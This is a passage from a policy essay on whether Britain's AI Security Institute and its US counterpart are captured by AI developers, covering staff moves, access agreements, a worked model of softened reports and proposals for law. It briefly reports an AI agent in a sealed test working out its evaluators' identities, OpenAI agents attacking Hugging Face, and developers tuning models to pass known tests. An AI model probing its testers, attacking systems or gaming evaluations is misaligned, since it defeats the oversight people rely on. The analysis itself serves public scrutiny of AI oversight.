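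The government kept Clifford in post under tighter terms until 6 November while it looked for a successor. During that time, ARIA could not form a partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the rules. McDonald told his officials to look for ways to strengthen their handling of conflicts, but he did not identify any conflict that recusal could not resolve. He also did not say when Clifford's talks with Anthropic began. An official hoping for a job offer has a conflict before he accepts it, and safeguards that begin when he announces his plans do not cover that period.

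Clifford worked on the Taskforce in 2023, and the body he helped to create now finds faults in Anthropic's models, so it would be a stretch to treat his job at Anthropic three years later as repayment for a favour. His relationships are a more reasonable concern. His new job presumably includes dealing with the British government, where he knows many of the people who make AI policy, and they may trust his account of Anthropic's plans more readily than a stranger's. In comments to The Guardian, Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, also objected that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution.

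An evaluator who moved from AISI to a developer would know which attacks AISI usually tries, and the company could train its model to resist those in particular. The model would then do better on AISI's tests without becoming much safer against other attackers.

### Politicians and White House officials

Many of the people who feature in stories about AI's revolving door never worked at a testing institute.

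| Person | Earlier public role | Company and role | Worked at an institute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic, head of beneficial deployments | Yes |
| Matt Clifford | Prime minister's AI adviser and ARIA chair | Anthropic, managing director of international affairs | No, but he helped to set up AISI's predecessor |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister | Anthropic and Microsoft, adviser | No, but he created AISI |
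| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser | OpenAI, head of Strategic Futures | No |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff | Anthropic, board member | No |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Co-leader of California's Frontier AI Working Group | Anthropic, trustee and then employee | No |

Ball was the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He then worked at a think tank, and in July 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead a team that helps its leaders shape policy on frontier AI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* (2026). His move is relevant to whether companies influence the White House, which can give CAISI orders, but it does not show that CAISI's evaluators were lenient toward OpenAI.

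Liddell's case is weaker still. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that he had joined its board, but he served in the White House during Trump's first term, which ended almost three years before the US AI Safety Institute existed. In January 2026, Cuéllar, who had helped lead a state group on AI policy, became a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic, he has since given up that position to join the company.

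The largest count of such moves is in the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). The project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, had found 98 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry by August 2026. It searched for former officials who worked at AI companies or sat on their boards, and checked their careers against biographies and government records. It defined the industry broadly to include chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI startups.

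The project acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed some of these people out of government, but argues that they could have found jobs elsewhere. That is true, but AI companies were hiring quickly, and an official with no loyalty to them might still have taken the best offer. The count also needs a total for comparison, since 98 would be a large share of 500 senior officials but a small share of 5,000. The count shows that AI companies hire widely among people who may return to power, but not how many of those hired had overseen AI.

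### The case for hiring from developers

Defenders of the institutes point out that few people outside the developers have worked on the most capable models. Companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they train these models, so a former employee may understand a result that would puzzle a university scientist. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, said Christiano was "precisely the caliber of expert we need". He had helped to develop a method that companies use to make models behave as intended, and he probably had a good idea of where it fails. He might also have been slow to give up on it, but someone who had never used it would have found it harder to judge.

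Expertise can also protect an institute from information capture, in which a company controls what officials know. Suppose AISI finds that a model gives dangerous advice on biology, and the developer replies that the testers used the wrong settings. An evaluator who has trained similar models can check that claim, while one who hasn't may have to accept it or ask the developer for more help. Hiring from developers may therefore make an institute less dependent on their explanations, though it also increases the risk that staff will sympathise with the developers.

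The pay cuts support the view that recruits want to serve the public. Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023. She told TIME that decisions about AI should be made outside the companies that build it, by a body "genuinely representing people".

Some recruits also left because they were worried about safety. Irving wrote that safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that market forces constantly pushed companies to choose speed over caution. He believed safety research inside a company also helps it build more powerful models. He thought the benefits often justified this, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". He asked many people for advice before moving, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

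Two departures from Google DeepMind in 2026 make Irving's explanation more believable, although neither researcher joined a government institute. Josh Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and went to METR because he feared what superintelligent AI might do. Bilal Chughtai resigned and called on companies to slow down, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). People who leave a company for such reasons might well judge it more harshly than a neutral evaluator would.

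This is a good answer to the charge that recruits are agents of their old employers, and I expect very few of them are. It is a less complete answer to Kwak. Irving published his essay on AISI's website to attract applicants, so it naturally presents the move in a good light. He also writes that most employees and leaders at AI companies "mean well". He has worked with many of them and may be right, but we would also expect cultural capture to produce a belief in former colleagues' good intentions, and that belief could lead an evaluator to accept a promise she should have checked.

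TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described AISI's researchers as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. They do avoid the pressure to release a product on time, but those who came from developers find it harder to leave behind friendships and their old team's way of seeing problems.

### Cooling-off periods, pay and wider recruitment

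Britain has placed conditions on some politicians who take jobs in AI. The committee that reviewed Sunak's role at Anthropic warned that the role could offer "unfair access and influence", and barred him from lobbying the government for the company. He said his work would be internally focused and that he would give his earnings to charity. The same committee barred Tom Tugendhat, an MP and former minister, for two years from lobbying for the AI company Brox.ai (Bicer, 2026, *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles*).

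A lobbying ban suits a former prime minister, who is valuable to a company partly because of his contacts. It would do little about an evaluator who returns to OpenAI as an engineer, because she would not need to lobby anyone. To remove her incentive to please OpenAI, the government would have to bar her from working there for a time. A one-year ban after two years at AISI would keep her out of the companies for three years, in a field where models improve every few months. Many good candidates would refuse the job on those terms, especially those with the recent experience that AISI lacks.

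A narrower rule would have fewer drawbacks. AISI could require evaluators to report job talks with a developer as soon as the talks begin, and immediately take those evaluators off work on that company's models. It could also bar recruits from deciding on findings about their former employer for a year or two. The recruits could still help design the tests, so AISI would benefit from their knowledge while someone else wrote the conclusions. This would be harder at CAISI, which may not have enough specialists to replace anyone who steps aside.

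Higher pay would help with recruitment, but the institutes cannot match what developers offer. Paying 30 evaluators $2 million each would cost $60 million a year, about two-thirds of AISI's £66 million budget and six times CAISI's. Raising AISI's ceiling to £250,000 for the same 30 people would cost about £3 million. That seems worth doing if it persuades them to stay for four years rather than two, since each time someone leaves, the institute loses knowledge and a developer gets another chance to make an offer. But developers would still pay about six times as much, so higher salaries would reduce the temptation only a little.

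Wider recruitment does more to address shared identity. Davies's career suggests that a talented graduate can learn to break safeguards without first working for a developer. AISI also needs skills that developers do not specialise in. For example, a microbiologist is better able than a former OpenAI engineer to judge whether a recipe for anthrax would work. The main drawback is that people who have never trained a large model will take longer to recognise a badly run test. Recruits from universities may also have the ties to industry that worried Carpenter.

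AISI could start by hiring people from outside the AI developers for the jobs where inside experience matters least. Running a difficult test may require someone who has built models, but a former bank examiner or accident investigator could decide whether the result is serious enough to publish. The engineers would then have to explain their findings to someone who had never worked with the developer's staff and had no prospect of a job there.

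## Dependence on developers for models, information and money

AISI and CAISI do not build frontier models, so they can usually test an unreleased model only if the company that made it agrees. This dependence might make an institute's staff afraid of offending the company, even if none of them came from industry.

### What an institute needs from a developer

Testers want early access to a model so that their findings can still change the product. A team can run its standard tests in two days, but six weeks gives it time to work out what is unusual about the model and design new tests. Testers also want a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply for most leading models.

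Institutes may also need technical help from developers. If testers connect a model's tools badly, the model may fail a hacking exercise it could have completed, and the testers will report that it is safer than it is. The developer's engineers are the most likely to notice the mistake.

Testers may need to know how a model was trained to interpret its results. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 biology questions correctly. If it had seen 50 of those questions in training and memorised the answers, it got only 40 of the other 50 right, so its score on new questions is 80 percent. The testers cannot make that correction unless the developer tells them what was in the training data.

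Developers have good reasons to limit some of this access. A thief who stole a model without safeguards would have a dangerous tool, and *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, weighs different kinds of access against the risks they create. Testers can leak information too. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in a sealed test environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite the institute's precautions. A developer could reasonably ask for better precautions before lending its most capable model. It could also use security as an excuse to withhold the model, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the concern was real.

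Open models largely avoid the problem, because an institute can test them without permission and remove the safeguards itself.

### What the voluntary agreements provide

In June 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised to give Britain early or priority access to their models. When the government set up AISI that November, it said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and that only governments could test for some national security risks because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Companies therefore get something from AISI in return for access. A government tester who can see secret research may be able to tell a developer whether its model's advice on a weapon would work, which the developer may not know.

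The AI Security Institute says it had begun testing models before release by February 2024. In April it agreed with its American counterpart to run joint tests and share access to models. In August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The two institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before the companies released them. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI continued this approach.

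None of these agreements lets an institute force a company to hand over a model. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, presented this as a strength in February 2025, calling AISI's work "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier developers (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) described the same arrangement as reliance on the companies' goodwill, which only legislation could change.

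The public also cannot easily find out whether a company has kept its promise. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their newest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). There may be commercial reasons for this, but a company could therefore refuse a test without anyone outside government noticing.

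American arrangements are even harder to inspect. The commentator Gary Marcus reported that the Trump administration had a secret framework for deciding which frontier models companies could release. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued to see the framework and obtained 132 pages of records, but these disclosed very little of it (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

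### How access could soften a report

An example with invented numbers shows how an institute might soften a report without anyone asking it to. Say that access to a developer's models lets the institute do 10 units of good for the public each year. The institute counts next year's benefit at 90 percent of this year's, the following year's at 90 percent of that, and so on. Access from next year onward is then worth:

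9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90

The institute now finds a serious flaw in the developer's newest model. It thinks a harsh report carries a 20 percent risk of permanently losing access, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 90 = 18 units. If the harsh report would do only 12 units more good than a soft one, the institute will publish the soft one. It will publish the harsh one only if it thinks the risk is below 12 ÷ 90, or about 13 percent.

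In this example, the developer has not threatened anyone, and the officials are not hoping for jobs and may be thinking only of the public. An official who cares more about future tests has more reason to soften the report. A director who expects to leave soon, and counts each year at half the value of the one before, would value future access at 10 and the expected loss at 2, so she would publish.

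Softening one report might be best for the public, since it protects access worth more than the report. But access is valuable largely because the institute will tell people what it finds. If regular softening reduced the benefit of access from 10 units a year to 4, future access would be worth only 36 units and the expected loss from publishing would fall to 7.2, so the institute should publish. An institute could easily miss this if it kept valuing its access at 10 units a year out of habit.

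Three changes would each make the harsh report worth publishing:

| Situation | Risk of losing access | Value of the access at risk | Expected loss | Report worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, no legal powers | 20% | 90 | 18 | Softened |
| A court would restore access after a year | 20% | 9 | 1.8 | Published |
| Five equally useful developers, one of which might withdraw | 20% | 18 | 3.6 | Published |
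| The developer fears looking as if it has something to hide | 5% | 90 | 4.5 | Published |

Having several willing developers helps an institute less if one has a much better model than the others, because the institute most needs to test that model. The others might also withdraw if they see a competitor embarrassed. A developer's concern for its reputation protects the institute only if people hear about a refusal. This is a good argument against the government's policy of giving no running commentary.

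Carpenter and Moss would probably not call the softened report a case of capture, because the developer did nothing to bring it about. They might do so if an executive had mentioned, shortly before publication, that the company was reviewing its cooperation with the institute. But the report would mislead readers just as much in either case.

### What AISI has published about leading models

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) published findings are evidence that dependence on developers has not silenced it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on two years of tests, AISI reported that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

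The government described the report's findings more gently. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledged that every system was vulnerable and that protection varied between companies, but added that "huge strides are being made". There was some evidence for this. The time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules, had risen roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, though that is still a short time for a determined attacker.

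AISI is also unlikely to lose access over a finding that applies to every system, because all the companies share the embarrassment and their customers do not learn which product is weakest. In the example above, such a report might carry a 2 percent risk and an expected loss of only 1.8. Reports that name one company and find its safeguards worse than its competitors' would be a better test of whether dependence affects AISI.

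We should also separate findings about capability from findings about safeguards. AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Anthropic had already said it was withholding the model from the public because the model might find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. AISI's result was alarming, but it supported the company's account and confirmed that its product was powerful. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards were easy to break would be harder for the company to welcome.

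AISI has published enough criticism that it is unlikely to be withholding it systematically. Outsiders cannot judge whether it softened particular reports, however, because they cannot compare the published versions with the drafts.

### The loss of access in 2026

In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The New York Times. Such access is easy to lose. The *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), by Australian campaigners, describes an American export control directive that in June suspended every foreign national's access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all its customers.

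In early September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its latest model, Mythos 5.1. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported the government's response that AISI worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

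On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The report came from two unnamed sources, one of them a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

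This reason is believable. If a new model can find weaknesses in hospital or government networks, American officials would want to repair their own networks before more people could use it. But the request also gave the White House control over what Britain could learn about American products, whether or not that was its aim.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and 11 October, but Anthropic was already withholding Mythos 5.1 in early September, so AISI went without it for longer. When Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models, he named only Gemini 4 Argon, so his statement does not establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome"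 when it relied on somebody else's technology.

There is no sign that Anthropic withheld the model to punish AISI for its findings. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the United States, and AISI's evaluation in April had largely confirmed what the company said about the earlier model. Anthropic also had more to lose by annoying the White House than by disappointing AISI. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's report, quotes the company as saying that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible.

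The dispute therefore shows how dependent AISI is, but it is poor evidence of capture by developers. It may still have made AISI's leaders more careful. De Zoete's letter said the institute's "trusted relationships" had enabled it to test models that represented major advances across the industry, and British officials played down the effect of the American request. Someone negotiating to get a model back has good reason to sound reassuring. Even so, de Zoete told Parliament that AISI did not have the model, whereas an institute determined to protect its relationships might have cited the rule against running commentary to avoid saying so.

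### Models that stay inside the company

De Zoete and his co-director, Nate Burnikell, warned the prime minister in a letter on 29 November that companies increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, Inc. Russia reported. Pre-deployment access does not solve this problem. The companies may never release some of these models, so governments and independent researchers may learn what the models can do only after a long delay.

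A developer could finish a model in January, use it to write code and run experiments, give it to AISI in May and release it in June. AISI would have received pre-deployment access, as the developer promised, but only after the developer had used the model for four months. If the model had made a subtle mistake in designing its successor, AISI's tests would come too late to prevent it.

The letter also shows how much AISI depends on developers for information. Its directors drew on the institute's own research, independent organisations and data from OpenAI and Anthropic. They cited Anthropic's estimate that Claude did most of the work on 26 percent of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher's AI agents did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.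 AISI cannot easily check such figures from outside, and its directors acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' own assessments.

A developer might want to bias these figures up or down. High figures might impress investors, and Anthropic sold its shares to the public in mid-November, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But they might also alarm legislators into passing stricter laws. A company can influence an institute without inventing anything, by choosing which measurements to share. This is a form of information capture if the company chooses them to steer officials' conclusions, but AISI may find it hard to know what it has not seen.

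Despite their dependence on developers, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, and that nobody had reliable evidence that those techniques would be enough for much more capable systems. They also complained that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether the companies keep to their own limits.

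AISI planned to propose voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models, reporting on automated research and managing risk. After reading the letter, Andy Burnham asked the companies to be open about what they knew and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, as 10 Downing Street announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He could do little more than ask, because he had no law to compel them.

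### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far more legal power over aircraft makers than AISI has over developers, but it also had trouble learning what it needed to know. American airlines cannot fly a new type of airliner until the FAA approves it. The agency has too few engineers to examine every part, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees do checks for it. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX while Boeing continued to pay them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they perceived possible undue pressure.

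The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software much more control over the aircraft, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not hear of it. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In 2020 the transportation committee of the House of Representatives concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that the agency had failed to oversee the company properly.

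AISI is better placed than the FAA in one respect, because its own staff run its tests. An AISI evaluator who finds a flaw in an OpenAI model does not have to report it to a manager at OpenAI. But the FAA could refuse to approve an aircraft, and it eventually grounded the 737 MAX, while AISI could only tell the developer about its concerns and perhaps publish them.

The change to MCAS is especially relevant to AI. If a developer gave AISI a model in May and then loosened its safeguards before releasing it in June, AISI's report would describe a product that nobody was using. Any agreement on access should therefore require the developer to report important changes and let the institute repeat its tests. The agreement would ideally define which changes count as important, because engineers under pressure to meet a release date may persuade themselves that a change is minor.

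The comparison has limits. An airliner has to meet detailed safety standards, and investigators can often trace a crash to a particular part. AI evaluators have no comparable standards, and a developer may not understand its own model well enough to tell them what they need to know. Developers will therefore sometimes fail to tell an institute something because they don't know it, rather than because they are hiding it.

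### Money and joint research

AISI also helps to run the Alignment Project, a research fund to which developers contribute. The fund supports outside researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants and total funding of £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, or about 21 percent. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business also back the fund, though it is less clear how much each contributed.

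AISI depends less on this money than on access to models. The money goes to outside researchers, and if OpenAI stopped contributing, the fund would still have more than £21 million and AISI could continue testing models on its £66 million annual budget. Losing access to OpenAI's models would do much more harm to AISI's main work.

A contribution could still affect which research gets done. Suppose two teams each apply for £500,000. One proposes a method that developers could use to make their models more obedient, and the other would study whether developers exaggerate the reliability of such methods. Both could be worthwhile, but a company contributing money could use the results of the first project and might be criticised by the second. AISI's staff might prefer the first without any contributor asking them to, particularly if they hope for more money next year.

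However, refusing the money would leave more alignment research inside the companies, where outsiders have less say over it. Independent researchers could also benefit from computing power that only large companies can offer. Accepting contributions seems reasonable if donors have no vote on individual grants and AISI publishes how much each donor gave. AISI could also reserve part of the government's contribution for research that criticises developers.

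AISI has a closer partnership with Google DeepMind. In December 2025 they signed a research memorandum of understanding, which is usually not legally binding. It provides for joint research and for sharing the company's models, data and ideas. One subject is how to monitor a model's reasoning, which an outside laboratory would struggle to study well without the company's help.

An AISI researcher might write a paper with Google DeepMind in March and evaluate its new model in June. The paper would help her understand the model, but she would also be judging her co-authors' work. If the paper had recommended a way to monitor the model, a bad result in June might make her method look weak. AISI could reduce the problem by having somebody else write the conclusions, as it could with recruits who used to work for a developer.

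Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder, mainly because managing grants might overstretch its technical staff. They would prefer it to make more use of Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use. They also want it to help British companies provide independent checks on AI. This work would give AISI a purpose that did not depend on early access to every new model. But promoting British testing companies might make AISI reluctant to criticise them.

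### European powers and a British law

The European Union has tried to replace developers' voluntary cooperation with legal duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It can demand documents and other information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk that could spread across the EU, especially after a warning from its scientific panel.

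The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing to provide access. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer therefore has much more to lose by refusing the Commission than by refusing AISI, and the Commission has less reason to soften its findings to keep a company's goodwill.

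These powers have limits. The Act does not provide for officials to test every frontier model before release, as AISI tries to do, and a reluctant developer may answer only the questions it is asked. The Commission therefore needs evaluators who know what to ask, which may lead it to recruit from the same companies as AISI does. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies offer in the EU, so it might not have covered Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations could use it.

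Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models. More than a year later, the LabourList opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had introduced no bill. It proposed making AISI the regulator, with the power to enforce a ban on developing superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a *UK ASI Security Bill*, which defines dangerous capabilities such as breaking into computer networks or obtaining large sums of money without human help. A regulator would need to examine the models to apply those definitions reliably.

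In the September letter challenging Matt Clifford's dual role, published by UK Parliament, Chi Onwurah also asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified the lack of statutory powers to access models as a gap in Britain's approach. Other gaps included the lack of independent verification of safety claims, of controls on how companies use models internally, and of the power to stop a dangerous system.

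A useful but fairly narrow British law could require any large developer that sells AI services in Britain to give AISI a version of each major new model without safeguards, perhaps four weeks before release. The developer would also have to report its most capable internal models and any important changes after testing. Without the duty to report internal models, a company could comply with the law and AISI could still learn about those models months late.

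If AISI itself became a regulator, engineers who now explain a model's weaknesses to AISI's testers might say less because their answers could lead to a fine, and companies might send lawyers to meetings instead. Parliament could avoid some of this by giving another body the power to punish companies that refuse access, while AISI continued to run the tests. AISI would still have to report serious violations, so the separation would not fully reassure developers.

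A British law would have done little about the American request in September. If the American government forbids a company to share a model that British law requires it to share, an American company will probably obey its own government, since its managers could face prosecution at home. Britain could threaten to exclude the company from its market, but the threat would have little effect for a model that nobody in Britain can buy, and carrying it out would harm British businesses if it cut off products they already use. Britain would need an agreement with the American government to protect its access from such requests.

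The law would be more effective against the problem in the numerical example, where an institute softens its findings because it fears that the developer will withdraw. If the developer had to keep providing models after a harsh report, AISI could publish the report and still test its next model. This is a better argument for a British law than the dispute over Mythos 5.1.

American legislation could help both institutes. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined other campaign groups in asking the Senate for mandatory and independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". On 30 November Amodei repeated his call for a law requiring embedded evaluators. He also wanted the law to let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. His support makes such a law more likely, but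 Congress would have to decide who chooses the evaluators, what they may see and whether they may publish it. If Congress left those decisions to the companies, the law would require evaluators, but their work would still depend on the companies' goodwill.

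## Shared beliefs about which AI risks matter

An institute with guaranteed access to models and no former OpenAI employees could still see AI much as OpenAI does. Its staff might read the same papers and worry about the same dangers as OpenAI's researchers. This shared outlook would be cognitive capture if the industry had caused it, but people also agree because they learned from the same teachers or looked at the same facts.

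### Four beliefs

Two evaluators can disagree about how well a model hacks and still both assume that hacking is the right thing to measure. A shared worldview consists of assumptions like this one. Four of them matter most for AISI:

1. Very capable AI is coming soon, and nobody can stop it.
2. The gravest harms are weapons, cyber attacks and loss of human control.
3. Testing finished models is the main remedy.
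4. The companies are partners in reducing the danger.

*Our Research Agenda*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2025, clearly reflects the second belief. AISI gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced models make worse. Its research covers cyber attacks, science that could help make weapons, crime, systems that act without human oversight, society's resilience to AI, and AI's influence over people. AISI also calls itself an "independent technical partner to labs", which is close to the fourth belief.

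AISI holds the other two less firmly. The UK government wrote in AISI's founding paper of November 2023 that AI is "not a natural phenomenon that is happening to us". Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, thinks that races between developers make AI more dangerous but are not inevitable. He also told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out every risk. AISI studies how to control and align models as well as how to test them. But if ministers hear mostly about test results, they may come to treat testing as the remedy, whatever AISI's scientists think.

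### The meeting in Downing Street

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that the group first discussed AI's economic benefits, and that Sunak then surprised his visitors by asking about its risks and why they had signed a declaration comparing AI's dangers to pandemics and nuclear war. According to *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by the UK government and the companies, the group discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", meaning threats to humanity's survival.

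Three years later, Sunak told The New York Times that the executives had warned him that AI progress was accelerating and would greatly affect national security, employment and the work of government. He said the speed had surprised even them. The accounts are compatible, since Sunak brought up the danger and the executives supplied much of the urgency. But his worry came partly from a declaration the executives had signed, so the meeting does not show that he had become worried independently.

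The government had set up the Taskforce that became AISI about a month before the executives spoke to Sunak, so that conversation did not persuade him to create it, though they may have influenced him earlier. In March, the government's white paper on AI had treated existential risk as improbable, yet in June Sunak told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of extreme risks. Kwak would expect this from a politician who cannot judge a technical argument and relies on the status of the people making it. Sunak had some reason to believe the warnings, since companies do not usually exaggerate the dangers of their own products, but a warning that a product could threaten humanity also advertises how powerful it is.

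The belief in partnership seems to have grown out of the negotiations that followed. British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then ask for the weights too. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. They concluded that keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing them.

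They still feared that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass. The companies agreed not to log AISI's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and AISI agreed not to type classified information into the models. A tester who wanted to know whether a model could help with a dangerous virus would ask about a harmless one instead. Irving told TIME that AISI wanted to stay on good terms with the developers and had little choice while testing was voluntary. His remark suggests that AISI treats companies as partners largely because it depends on them. If so, a law guaranteeing access would probably weaken the belief that they are partners.

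### The safety community and its funders

The fear that people could lose control of AI is much older than OpenAI. In the foreword to AISI's founding paper, the technology secretary quoted I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker who wrote in the 1960s about machines that could design better machines than people can. By the 2010s a network of researchers, nonprofits and donors, many of them associated with effective altruism, was working on the problem.

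In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" for a group of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want to see adopted. Governments turn to such groups when a problem is technical and uncertain, and members who take government jobs bring the group's ideas with them. Haas had studied scientists who helped to persuade Mediterranean governments to control pollution. He expected members of an epistemic community, unlike lobbyists, to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes.

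AISI's predecessor, the Taskforce, had close ties to the AI safety community. Byline Times (2023) described the ties of one member, Paul Christiano, who later joined the American institute. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano worked. He was advising the foundation at the time and living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised Christiano's nonprofit, which the British government chose as a partner for the Bletchley summit.

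Kwak worried about relationships like these, but in 2017 the money went from the safety community to the company. A donor that gives a young laboratory $30 million can influence what it works on. The ties also make it hard to separate the community from the industry, since Christiano belonged to both.

Some of the industry's allies regard the safety community as an opponent. David Sacks, who later attacked METR's ties to Anthropic, accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a global campaign about "Godlike" AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited polls in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The polls are weak evidence, because the two countries differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's spending. Still, his hostility suggests that the community does not simply promote what the whole industry wants.

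AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies the social effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously. But it argues that effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations, receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. On this view, companies helped the fear of losing control of AI get more attention than other fears, though they did not invent it.

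### Three explanations and what they predict

AISI may share developers' beliefs because companies set its agenda, because one research community shaped both, or because the evidence supports the beliefs. The explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What AISI would study | What it would neglect | Who else would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies set the agenda | Risks that make products look powerful or justify rules companies want | Anything that threatens revenue or the freedom to build | Mainly people whom the companies employ or fund |
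| A research community shaped both | The community's old concerns, even if the results embarrass developers | Harms that other fields study, even those that developers discuss freely | Members of the community, wherever they work |
| The evidence supports the beliefs | The most serious risks, with changes as results come in | Smaller risks, and those that others handle well | Outsiders who examine the same evidence |

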